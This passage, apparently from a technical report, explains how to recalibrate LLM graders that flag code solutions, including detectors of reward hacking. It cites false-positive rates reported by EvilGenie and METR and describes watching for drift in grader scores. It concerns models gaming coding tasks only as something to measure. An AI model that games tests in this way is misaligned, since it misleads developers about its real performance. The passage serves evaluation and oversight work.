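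If only the model or the prompt changes, the experts' scores for the old sample are still valid, so the developer can run the new grader on the same code and fit the map or cut-off again. Subasic and colleagues needed less than ten milliseconds for a fit, and they recommend a separate fit for each task and criterion. The sample should stay private, since a future model may otherwise have seen it in training.

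A change in the code being graded, such as a different programming language, a new coding agent, or a move from single functions to changes across a whole repository, takes more work because it requires new expert scores. Error rates measured in other settings are a poor substitute. EvilGenie (Gabor et al.) reports a false-positive rate of about 1% for GPT-5 on contest problems, while METR found 4.6% for gaming detection on more complex tasks. Correcting the 4.5% of runs that GPT-5 flagged in EvilGenie gives 4.3% with EvilGenie's own error rates, but slightly less than zero with METR's.

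A developer can watch for both kinds of change by tracking the share of items at each raw score. If the shares change, rerunning the grader on the old sample helps to find the cause. Different scores on the old sample mean that the grader has changed, perhaps because the provider updated the model without notice. If the scores are the same as before, the new code probably differs from the old sample, and experts need to grade some of it before anyone relies on the old cut-off.
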